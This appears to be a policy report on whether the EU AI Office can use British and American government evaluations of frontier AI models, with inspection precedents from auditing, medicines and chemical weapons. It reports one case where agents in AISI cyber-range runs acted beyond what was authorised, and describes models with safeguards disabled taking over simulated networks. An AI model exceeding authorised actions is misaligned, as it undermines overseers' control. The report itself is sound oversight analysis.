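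The Commission can still treat a foreign test as one piece of evidence among others. In competition cases, the EU's courts let the Commission use almost any kind of evidence and ask mainly whether it is reliable. They would probably do the same under the AI Act. A published AISI result could help show that a company had overlooked an obvious risk, or prompt the scientific panel to send the AI Office an alert. But the Commission would have to understand the test well enough to defend it in court.

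The European Commission could in theory appoint AISI as its independent expert, so that AISI's tests counted as the Commission's own evaluation. But under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with AI providers, and AISI has agreements with the companies it tests. The expert must also keep sensitive information confidential and available to the Commission, which might be hard for a body that answers to British ministers to promise.

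Developers could also use a foreign test to resist a European one. A company might send the AI Office a thorough AISI report and argue that the Office has enough information and therefore no grounds for a compliance evaluation. The Office could still evaluate the model for systemic risk.

### Confidential results

Published reports usually leave out details a regulator would want, such as full transcripts and the test questions. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. That country must have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU that guarantees adequate protection.

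It is doubtful whether AISI and CAISI count as regulatory authorities. AISI calls itself a research organisation within a government department, and both bodies test American models by agreement. A court might interpret the term broadly enough to include them, because the provision is meant to help authorities cooperate. But a developer that wanted to keep its data out of the exchange could reasonably argue that they do not qualify.

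The EU may also lack a suitable arrangement with either country. It has agreements with both on protecting classified information, but a company's trade secrets are not normally classified. In April 2024 the AI Office and CAISI's predecessor committed to a scientific dialogue on subjects such as benchmarks and risks, but they did not promise to protect developers' test data.

Whether AISI can share its results with the AI Office probably depends more on its promises to the developer than on Article 78(5). The easiest solution is for the developer to agree in advance that AISI may share its findings. If the developer does not agree, the AI Office can use Article 91 to request the developer's copy of the report. That request would not obtain the important details if AISI had withheld them from the developer or the government had classified them.

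AISI might itself hesitate to share its test questions with the Commission, because the tested company's lawyers could end up reading them. The Commission has to show a company at least a redacted version of any document it cites in its preliminary findings against that company. The Implementing Regulation keeps the confidential and internal documents of "other competent authorities" out of the file that companies can see, but it lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

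### What AISI and CAISI test

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. In about its first two years, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these do not legally oblige the companies to submit a model.

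CAISI's predecessor reached its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does. The two issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Since then AISI has continued to publish detailed results, while CAISI's best-known reports have been about Chinese models. The public has tended to learn CAISI's opinions of American models from their developers, as when Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised Fable 5's safeguards. European officials can therefore learn more from CAISI's website about the Chinese model Kimi than about Claude.

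The American review is also hard to assess from outside. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). If an American developer told the AI Office that its model had passed the US review, the Office could not look up what the review involved.

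### The tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how useful its work can be to others. No EU body had access to the model, but European agencies could read a fairly precise account of what it could do.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

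The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must link many steps into one attack. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

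AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The test ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

The April results were soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version from a later stage of development) under the same product name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement. A regulator that relied on the April report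 would have underestimated the May version.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, which it first used in the autumn, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted by AISI for the models to find, and it follows many standard defensive practices. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

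AISI tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours reported in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence that it can do this reliably, although a true success rate of about 75% would still be compatible with that result. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

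Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the AI Security Institute (AISI) had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to the summary of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the other hand, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

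### How access broke down in September

The order of June 2026 interrupted AISI's work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its next access problem did not involve an order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the *Financial Times* reported that it had not submitted the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

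British officials told the newspaper that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The British government replied that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the problem then seemed limited to one company.

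On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were apparently Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. The US government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

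A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Under that policy, AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra early only if American agencies had finished with the model in time. The request may therefore have been meant as a delay. But if the delay lasts until launch, AISI can't find problems in time for the developer to fix them before release. After launch, AISI can use the public version like any customer, but it still needs the developer's help to test the model without safeguards.

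On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story from Reuters, which had received no immediate comment from the administration or the companies. AISI's testing of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, is better evidence that access resumed, at least for OpenAI.

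It is less clear whether Anthropic has also resumed early sharing. The December report covers only OpenAI's models, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

Washington may still influence who gets restricted models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the administration was choosing which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. Britain, one of the United States' closest security partners, lost early access for some weeks because of a request with no published legal basis. If the AI Office relied on British evaluations, it would depend indirectly on that access.

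### The Seoul meeting and the network of institutes

Other countries' institutes had noticed the same weakness before September. Their delegates met in Seoul in July, soon after the US government lifted the order against Anthropic. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that they called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, also saw growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls would put other countries at a strategic disadvantage. Advance notice would have let AISI save its data and finish urgent tests in June, but it would not have kept the models available.

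Many of these bodies already cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The EU takes part through the AI Office.

The network has run several joint tests. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, in 2024, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts. The second tested safeguards in ten languages, using models from Mistral and Google. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for risks including fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

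These exercises mainly compared testing methods. Testers can get different results from the same model because they word a prompt differently, allow more attempts or grade the answers by another standard. The joint tests helped them find such differences, and the AI Office needs to know what a British score means before it can rely on one. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The network cannot make a developer submit a restricted model, and it gives the AI Office no right to see a confidential test of one.

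### When is a foreign test good enough?

The AI Office could judge a foreign test by six criteria, shown here with AISI's December result for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Criterion | What the December test offers | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Same version as the one on the market | A pre-release version without cyber safeguards | For the model's underlying ability, probably. For the public product, no |
| Relevant risk | Attacks on company networks | For cyberattacks only |
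| Timing | Tests shortly before launch, results two weeks after it | Too late for a decision about release |
| Raw data | A public technical report | Probably not enough to recheck each run |
| Independence | A government tester with no stake in OpenAI | Mostly |
| Right to retest | None through AISI | No |

The first criterion causes the most trouble. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky security work than the tested version had, and with extra checks on customers who want broader access. The AI Office could therefore rely on the December result to show that, without safeguards, the model can take over a hardened network that nobody is defending. OpenAI would find this hard to dispute, because it gives the model its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". But the result doesn't show how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal, and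 an enforcement case would probably depend on that. The AI Office could start to investigate this question through the public API.

AISI's independence is also limited. It does not sell AI, and it published a result that could alarm OpenAI's customers, but it needs OpenAI's goodwill to test the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid serious disputes. The concern is stronger for CAISI because it belongs to the department that promotes American technology exports. The EU's rules on its scientific panel, published on EUR-Lex, call for experts who are independent of every AI provider, but that requirement does not cover independence from governments.

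A right to retest might be fairly inexpensive to use. At the median cost, another twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would take about $2,000 in model usage. The range itself is the expensive part, so the AI Office would need to borrow it from AISI. AISI might worry that details of the range would leak to developers, who could then train their models on them.

Simpler tests would not need the whole original set of questions. If a model gives dangerous answers to 5% of a certain kind of request, 60 random requests of that kind have about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. At 1%, the AI Office would need about 300 requests for the same chance. A small team could run a check of that size on each important model and investigate further only when its results differed from AISI's.

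### Expertise and dependence

The main argument for relying on American and British evaluations is that the AI Office has too few people. Its safety team of about 38 has other risks to cover and would have struggled to spend five months building one cyber range. Reliance also reduces the risk that a model is stolen. If AISI has already tested a version without safeguards, giving a second tester access makes theft slightly more likely, and the benefit may be small if that tester only repeats AISI's work.

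However, a single tester's mistakes would affect everyone who relied on it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a serious one. While comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, it found that agents had behaved in ways it had not authorised. In an October post, it described security changes to its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. AISI deserves credit for publishing this, and the configuration error in Zero Energy was much less serious. But both are good reasons for the AI Office to be able to check the results it uses.

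The British and American governments also choose what to test for their own purposes, and both have concentrated on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These threats overlap with the AI Act's systemic risks, but the Act also covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights, and the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to assess harmful manipulation. If the AI Office depended on foreign tests, it would have the least information about the risks those governments consider least important. And when CAISI's findings bear on a dispute between the US government and a developer, as they did in June, the government has a reason to publish only the findings that support its position.

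Developers probably show AISI a good deal because it cannot punish them. If AISI regularly passed confidential results to a regulator that can, developers might show it less, and both authorities would know less than before. Supporters of sharing may underestimate this danger. The AI Office can avoid it by using published results. For confidential results, it would do better to get the developer's consent or request the report directly from the company.

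The AI Office should also trust a report that a model succeeded at a dangerous task more than a report that it failed. It can reasonably open an inquiry when AISI reports that a model broke into a network. But a failed attempt might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing time or a newer checkpoint, as Mythos Preview's second attempt at Cooling Tower suggests. The AI Office should therefore use its few testers mainly on models that foreign institutes have found safe or have not been allowed to test.

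## How have other inspectors worked around state secrecy?

States have opened sensitive material to foreign inspectors when refusing would have done them too much harm, or when the inspectors could check what they needed to without seeing the secrets. American audit inspectors gained access to Chinese accounting files after Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country cover secret equipment while inspectors search for chemicals. Medicine regulators in the EU and the United States mostly accept each other's factory inspections, but only after years of checking. AI models are a harder case because developers may update them within weeks and anyone who copies the weights has the whole model.

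### Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong obstructed it for over a decade, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on its later agreement with China. They cited state secrets law, among other grounds, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). The concern had some basis, since an auditor's working papers on a state-owned oil company might well include the company's dealings with ministries.

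Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents complete inspections, as a notice in the Federal Register explains. After three consecutive years of such findings, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, would have to ban trading in the companies that the uninspected firms audited. The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. The finding affected 15 accounting firms, whose clients included more than 160 listed companies worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022).

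The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 but did not publish it, and their descriptions differed in emphasis. The PCAOB stressed that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that it could see complete audit papers, keep what it needed and interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator said that Chinese officials would "take part in and assist in" the interviews, and the PCAOB was to receive documents through the regulator. China Daily (2022) presented the agreement as reciprocal, with each side helping the other's inspections.

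Under the compromise on secrecy, inspectors could view restricted data, such as personal information, without taking a copy, and China made listed companies mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information. Davis Polk therefore expected the companies to help decide whether the material they gave their auditors contained state secrets. The arrangement let the American side insist on unredacted files while the Chinese side kept some control over what went into them. But an inspector with complete access to a file can't easily tell what a company left out of it.

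The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They chose eight audits, including types that China had previously refused to open, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines for transferring documents. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing its inspections.

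In seven of the eight audits, the PCAOB (2023) found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, a result the board considered normal for a first inspection. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* lists $7.9 million in fines on three China-based firms and four people in November 2023. In July 2025 the board also barred a Hong Kong firm, partly over its work for the coffee chain Luckin, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

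Some sensitive companies avoided the problem by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

The access has lasted four years, under continuing pressure. In December 2022, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October, the PCAOB's chair watched inspections in Shanghai, the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The programme may face a greater threat in the United States. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the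 Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes staff cuts and suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms.

### Medicine factories

The EU and the United States faced a milder problem with medicines. Each was sending inspectors to factories on the other's territory that the local authority had already visited. A 1998 agreement was supposed to end the duplication, but the two sides never finished assessing each other's inspectorates, so it did not come into operation. A new version took effect on 1 November 2017.

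The EU and the US assessed each other's inspectors before relying on them. The European Commission confirmed in June 2017 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* (2019). Because EU law leaves national authorities some discretion, the FDA decided to assess each member state's inspectorate separately. It first relied on eight, including those of France, Italy and Malta, as JD Supra reported at the time.

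Under the terms described in RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*, the agreement could lapse if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28, four days before the deadline. The assessments had taken five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

Companies and regulators both gained from the agreement. *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019) reported that European importers could stop retesting medicines made in the United States. The Belgian regulator, FAMHP, expected the agreement to free inspectors for other work (*EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, 2019). The US and EU extended the agreement to veterinary medicines in 2023, and FDA's *European Union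 (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

*No more FDA Inspections in the EU* quotes official guidance under which each side keeps "the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time". The FDA is expected only to avoid repeating a recognised authority's inspections. This makes reliance safer, because a regulator that begins to doubt its partner can send its own inspectors without first ending the agreement.

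### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with secrecy most directly. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including a military base. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. They can stay at the site for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

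In return, the host gets "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. Inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with an agreed list, so they do not reveal what else the site makes. If a site has many similar buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random.

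The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must stick to facts relevant to the suspicion, so a host does not have to reveal how a missile works to show that it contains no nerve agent. Britain tested these methods at its own defence sites while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

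Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether managed access would work if a powerful country were accused of a violation. The United States has also added its own limits on inspections. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate approved the treaty on the condition that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there.

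### Would these methods work for AI models?

The threat behind the audit agreement was believable largely because Congress had left the SEC little discretion. A trading ban would have followed even though American investors owned many of the shares and would have lost money. The AI Act lets the Commission decide whether to fine a company or request a model's withdrawal, so a home state can hope to bargain. The EU could copy the American method by banning the sale of any model that has not been inspected by a fixed date, though this would probably need new legislation. Enforcing such a ban would also hurt Europe more than delistings would have hurt the United States, because the best American models are harder to replace than shares in PetroChina, which investors could have swapped for those of another oil company.

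Speed is the bigger difficulty. The PCAOB published its first reports about eight months after its inspectors reached Hong Kong. That delay matters little for an audit, because last year's accounts do not change, but an AI developer could release two new versions of a model in that time. An agreement on AI would therefore have to cover a developer's future models as well as its current ones, and settle in advance who the inspectors are, where they work and how soon they get access.

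Under the medicines agreement, inspectors check how a factory works, including its records, cleaning and quality tests, so they don't have to return for every batch. AI regulators could similarly inspect how a company tests its models, protects its weights and makes release decisions. These procedures change more slowly than the models, and regulators can inspect them without a copy of the weights. But a well-run testing process can still miss a dangerous ability in a particular model, so regulators would also need quick checks of each major release.

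Managed access suits those checks if the regulator has a narrow question. For example, if the AI Office wanted to know whether a model without safeguards can break into a certain kind of network, it could send a sealed test to the developer's servers. The developer could then return the score and a record of each attempt without revealing the weights. Random selection would help with documents too. If a company held 200 test reports and ten showed a serious failure, inspectors who picked 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

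The comparison with chemical inspections fails for open-ended questions. Chemical inspectors have a list of substances to look for, but there is no complete list of the dangerous things a model might do. A host allowed to hide whatever is irrelevant to the inspectors' question could also hide evidence of a danger nobody had thought of.

Inspectors would also need to know that they had tested the right model. The developer could give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Inspectors could compare it with the hash of the model that serves European customers, which would reveal a substitution without disclosing the weights. Someone would still have to verify that the computer was reporting the true hash, and each update would produce a new hash and might require new tests.

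Control over copies matters more for AI than it did for audit papers, because a leaked audit file exposes only one company's accounts for one year. View-only access is therefore a better precedent for weights than the PCAOB's right to retain documents. Reciprocity is harder to arrange for AI than it was for medicines. The United States and the EU each had medicine factories that the other wanted to check, but Europe has few frontier models to open to American inspectors in return.

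### EU teams inside the companies

Hungary's government has made the most ambitious proposal for access, a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, which it suggested in an informal discussion paper in October 2026. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts would join developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and be able to slow or stop work on models they judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough and that European countries would achieve more together than separately.

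Applying the plan to a developer in California would require US consent to the officials' presence and a change to the AI Act's exemption for research and development. The main objection is that the US government would be very unlikely to let foreign officials halt work on a model it regards as a security asset. Another is that hosts tolerate managed access because inspectors are there to answer a narrow question, while a team present throughout development would see almost everything.

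A weaker version, without the power to stop development, looks more achievable. Martino Lena notes that an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already commits the company to embedded outside evaluators. The EU could ask for some of them to report to the AI Office. Martino Lena doubts that access alone would be enough, since companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, and that companies be required to disclose and explain their choices at each one.

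### Exemptions and guarantees from Washington

A standing US licence or exemption would let named allied regulators keep testing a model when the US government restricts it for other foreigners. No government appears to have published a detailed proposal, but Britain asked the White House for an exemption during the June order. BIS could create one by rule, without waiting for Congress. Because BIS restricted Anthropic's models by letter, the exemption would have to be written so that it still applies when such a letter arrives. BIS could limit it to vetted staff working on the developer's servers, which would address much of the US concern that technology might leak through an ally. The main weakness is that BIS could withdraw the exemption as quickly as it granted it.

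An agreement between governments might last longer than a commercial contract. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on such contracts, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also makes guaranteed access to frontier AI a central aim. It focuses on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

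Both documents are mainly about being able to use the models. A guarantee that hospitals and banks can keep using a model would not entitle a regulator to examine its internal states, so the EU would have to negotiate inspection rights explicitly. The AI Office could not sign such a deal on its own authority. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approval of a competition agreement with the United States because the Commission had no power to conclude it alone. The member states, acting through the Council, had to approve the agreement. A US president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually end it.

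The hardest objection is that no government wants to promise continued access to something it might one day consider too dangerous to share. In response, Woodward and Rogoyski cite the history of satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States might deny others its GPS signal. Washington might therefore accept some limits on its power to cut allies off if they would otherwise build competing models. The threat is less convincing for AI, given the cost of a European frontier project, and allies that turned to Chinese open models could face American pressure to stop. They warn that one government would then control both a country's main supply of AI models and its fallback.

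### Wider international bodies

The civil-society groups that wrote to the European Council support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel its members. If Canada has a similar body in mind, governments could set it up without a treaty, and it could develop common tests and rules for handling confidential results. Regulators would gain access to models only if members also accepted binding inspections, and the board would matter little unless the United States, and preferably China, took part.

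Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A political declaration would need no ratification, but it could not override an American or Chinese export control. The G20 works by consensus and includes both countries, so the text on independent checks could easily become too vague to help an inspector. The EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but has so far failed to win over President Trump, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk.

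### What the American bills leave out

Three proposals in Congress would create an American regulator for frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as *Transformer* reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). None of the provisions reported so far covers sharing results or access with foreign regulators, and none of the proposals is law.

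This omission could matter because US officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The medicines agreement depended on a 2012 act of Congress that let the FDA recognise foreign inspections and share certain confidential information with foreign governments. A new AI regulator would probably need similar powers before it could send the EU a full test report. It would at least qualify more clearly for confidential exchanges than CAISI, which may not count as a regulator under the AI Act.
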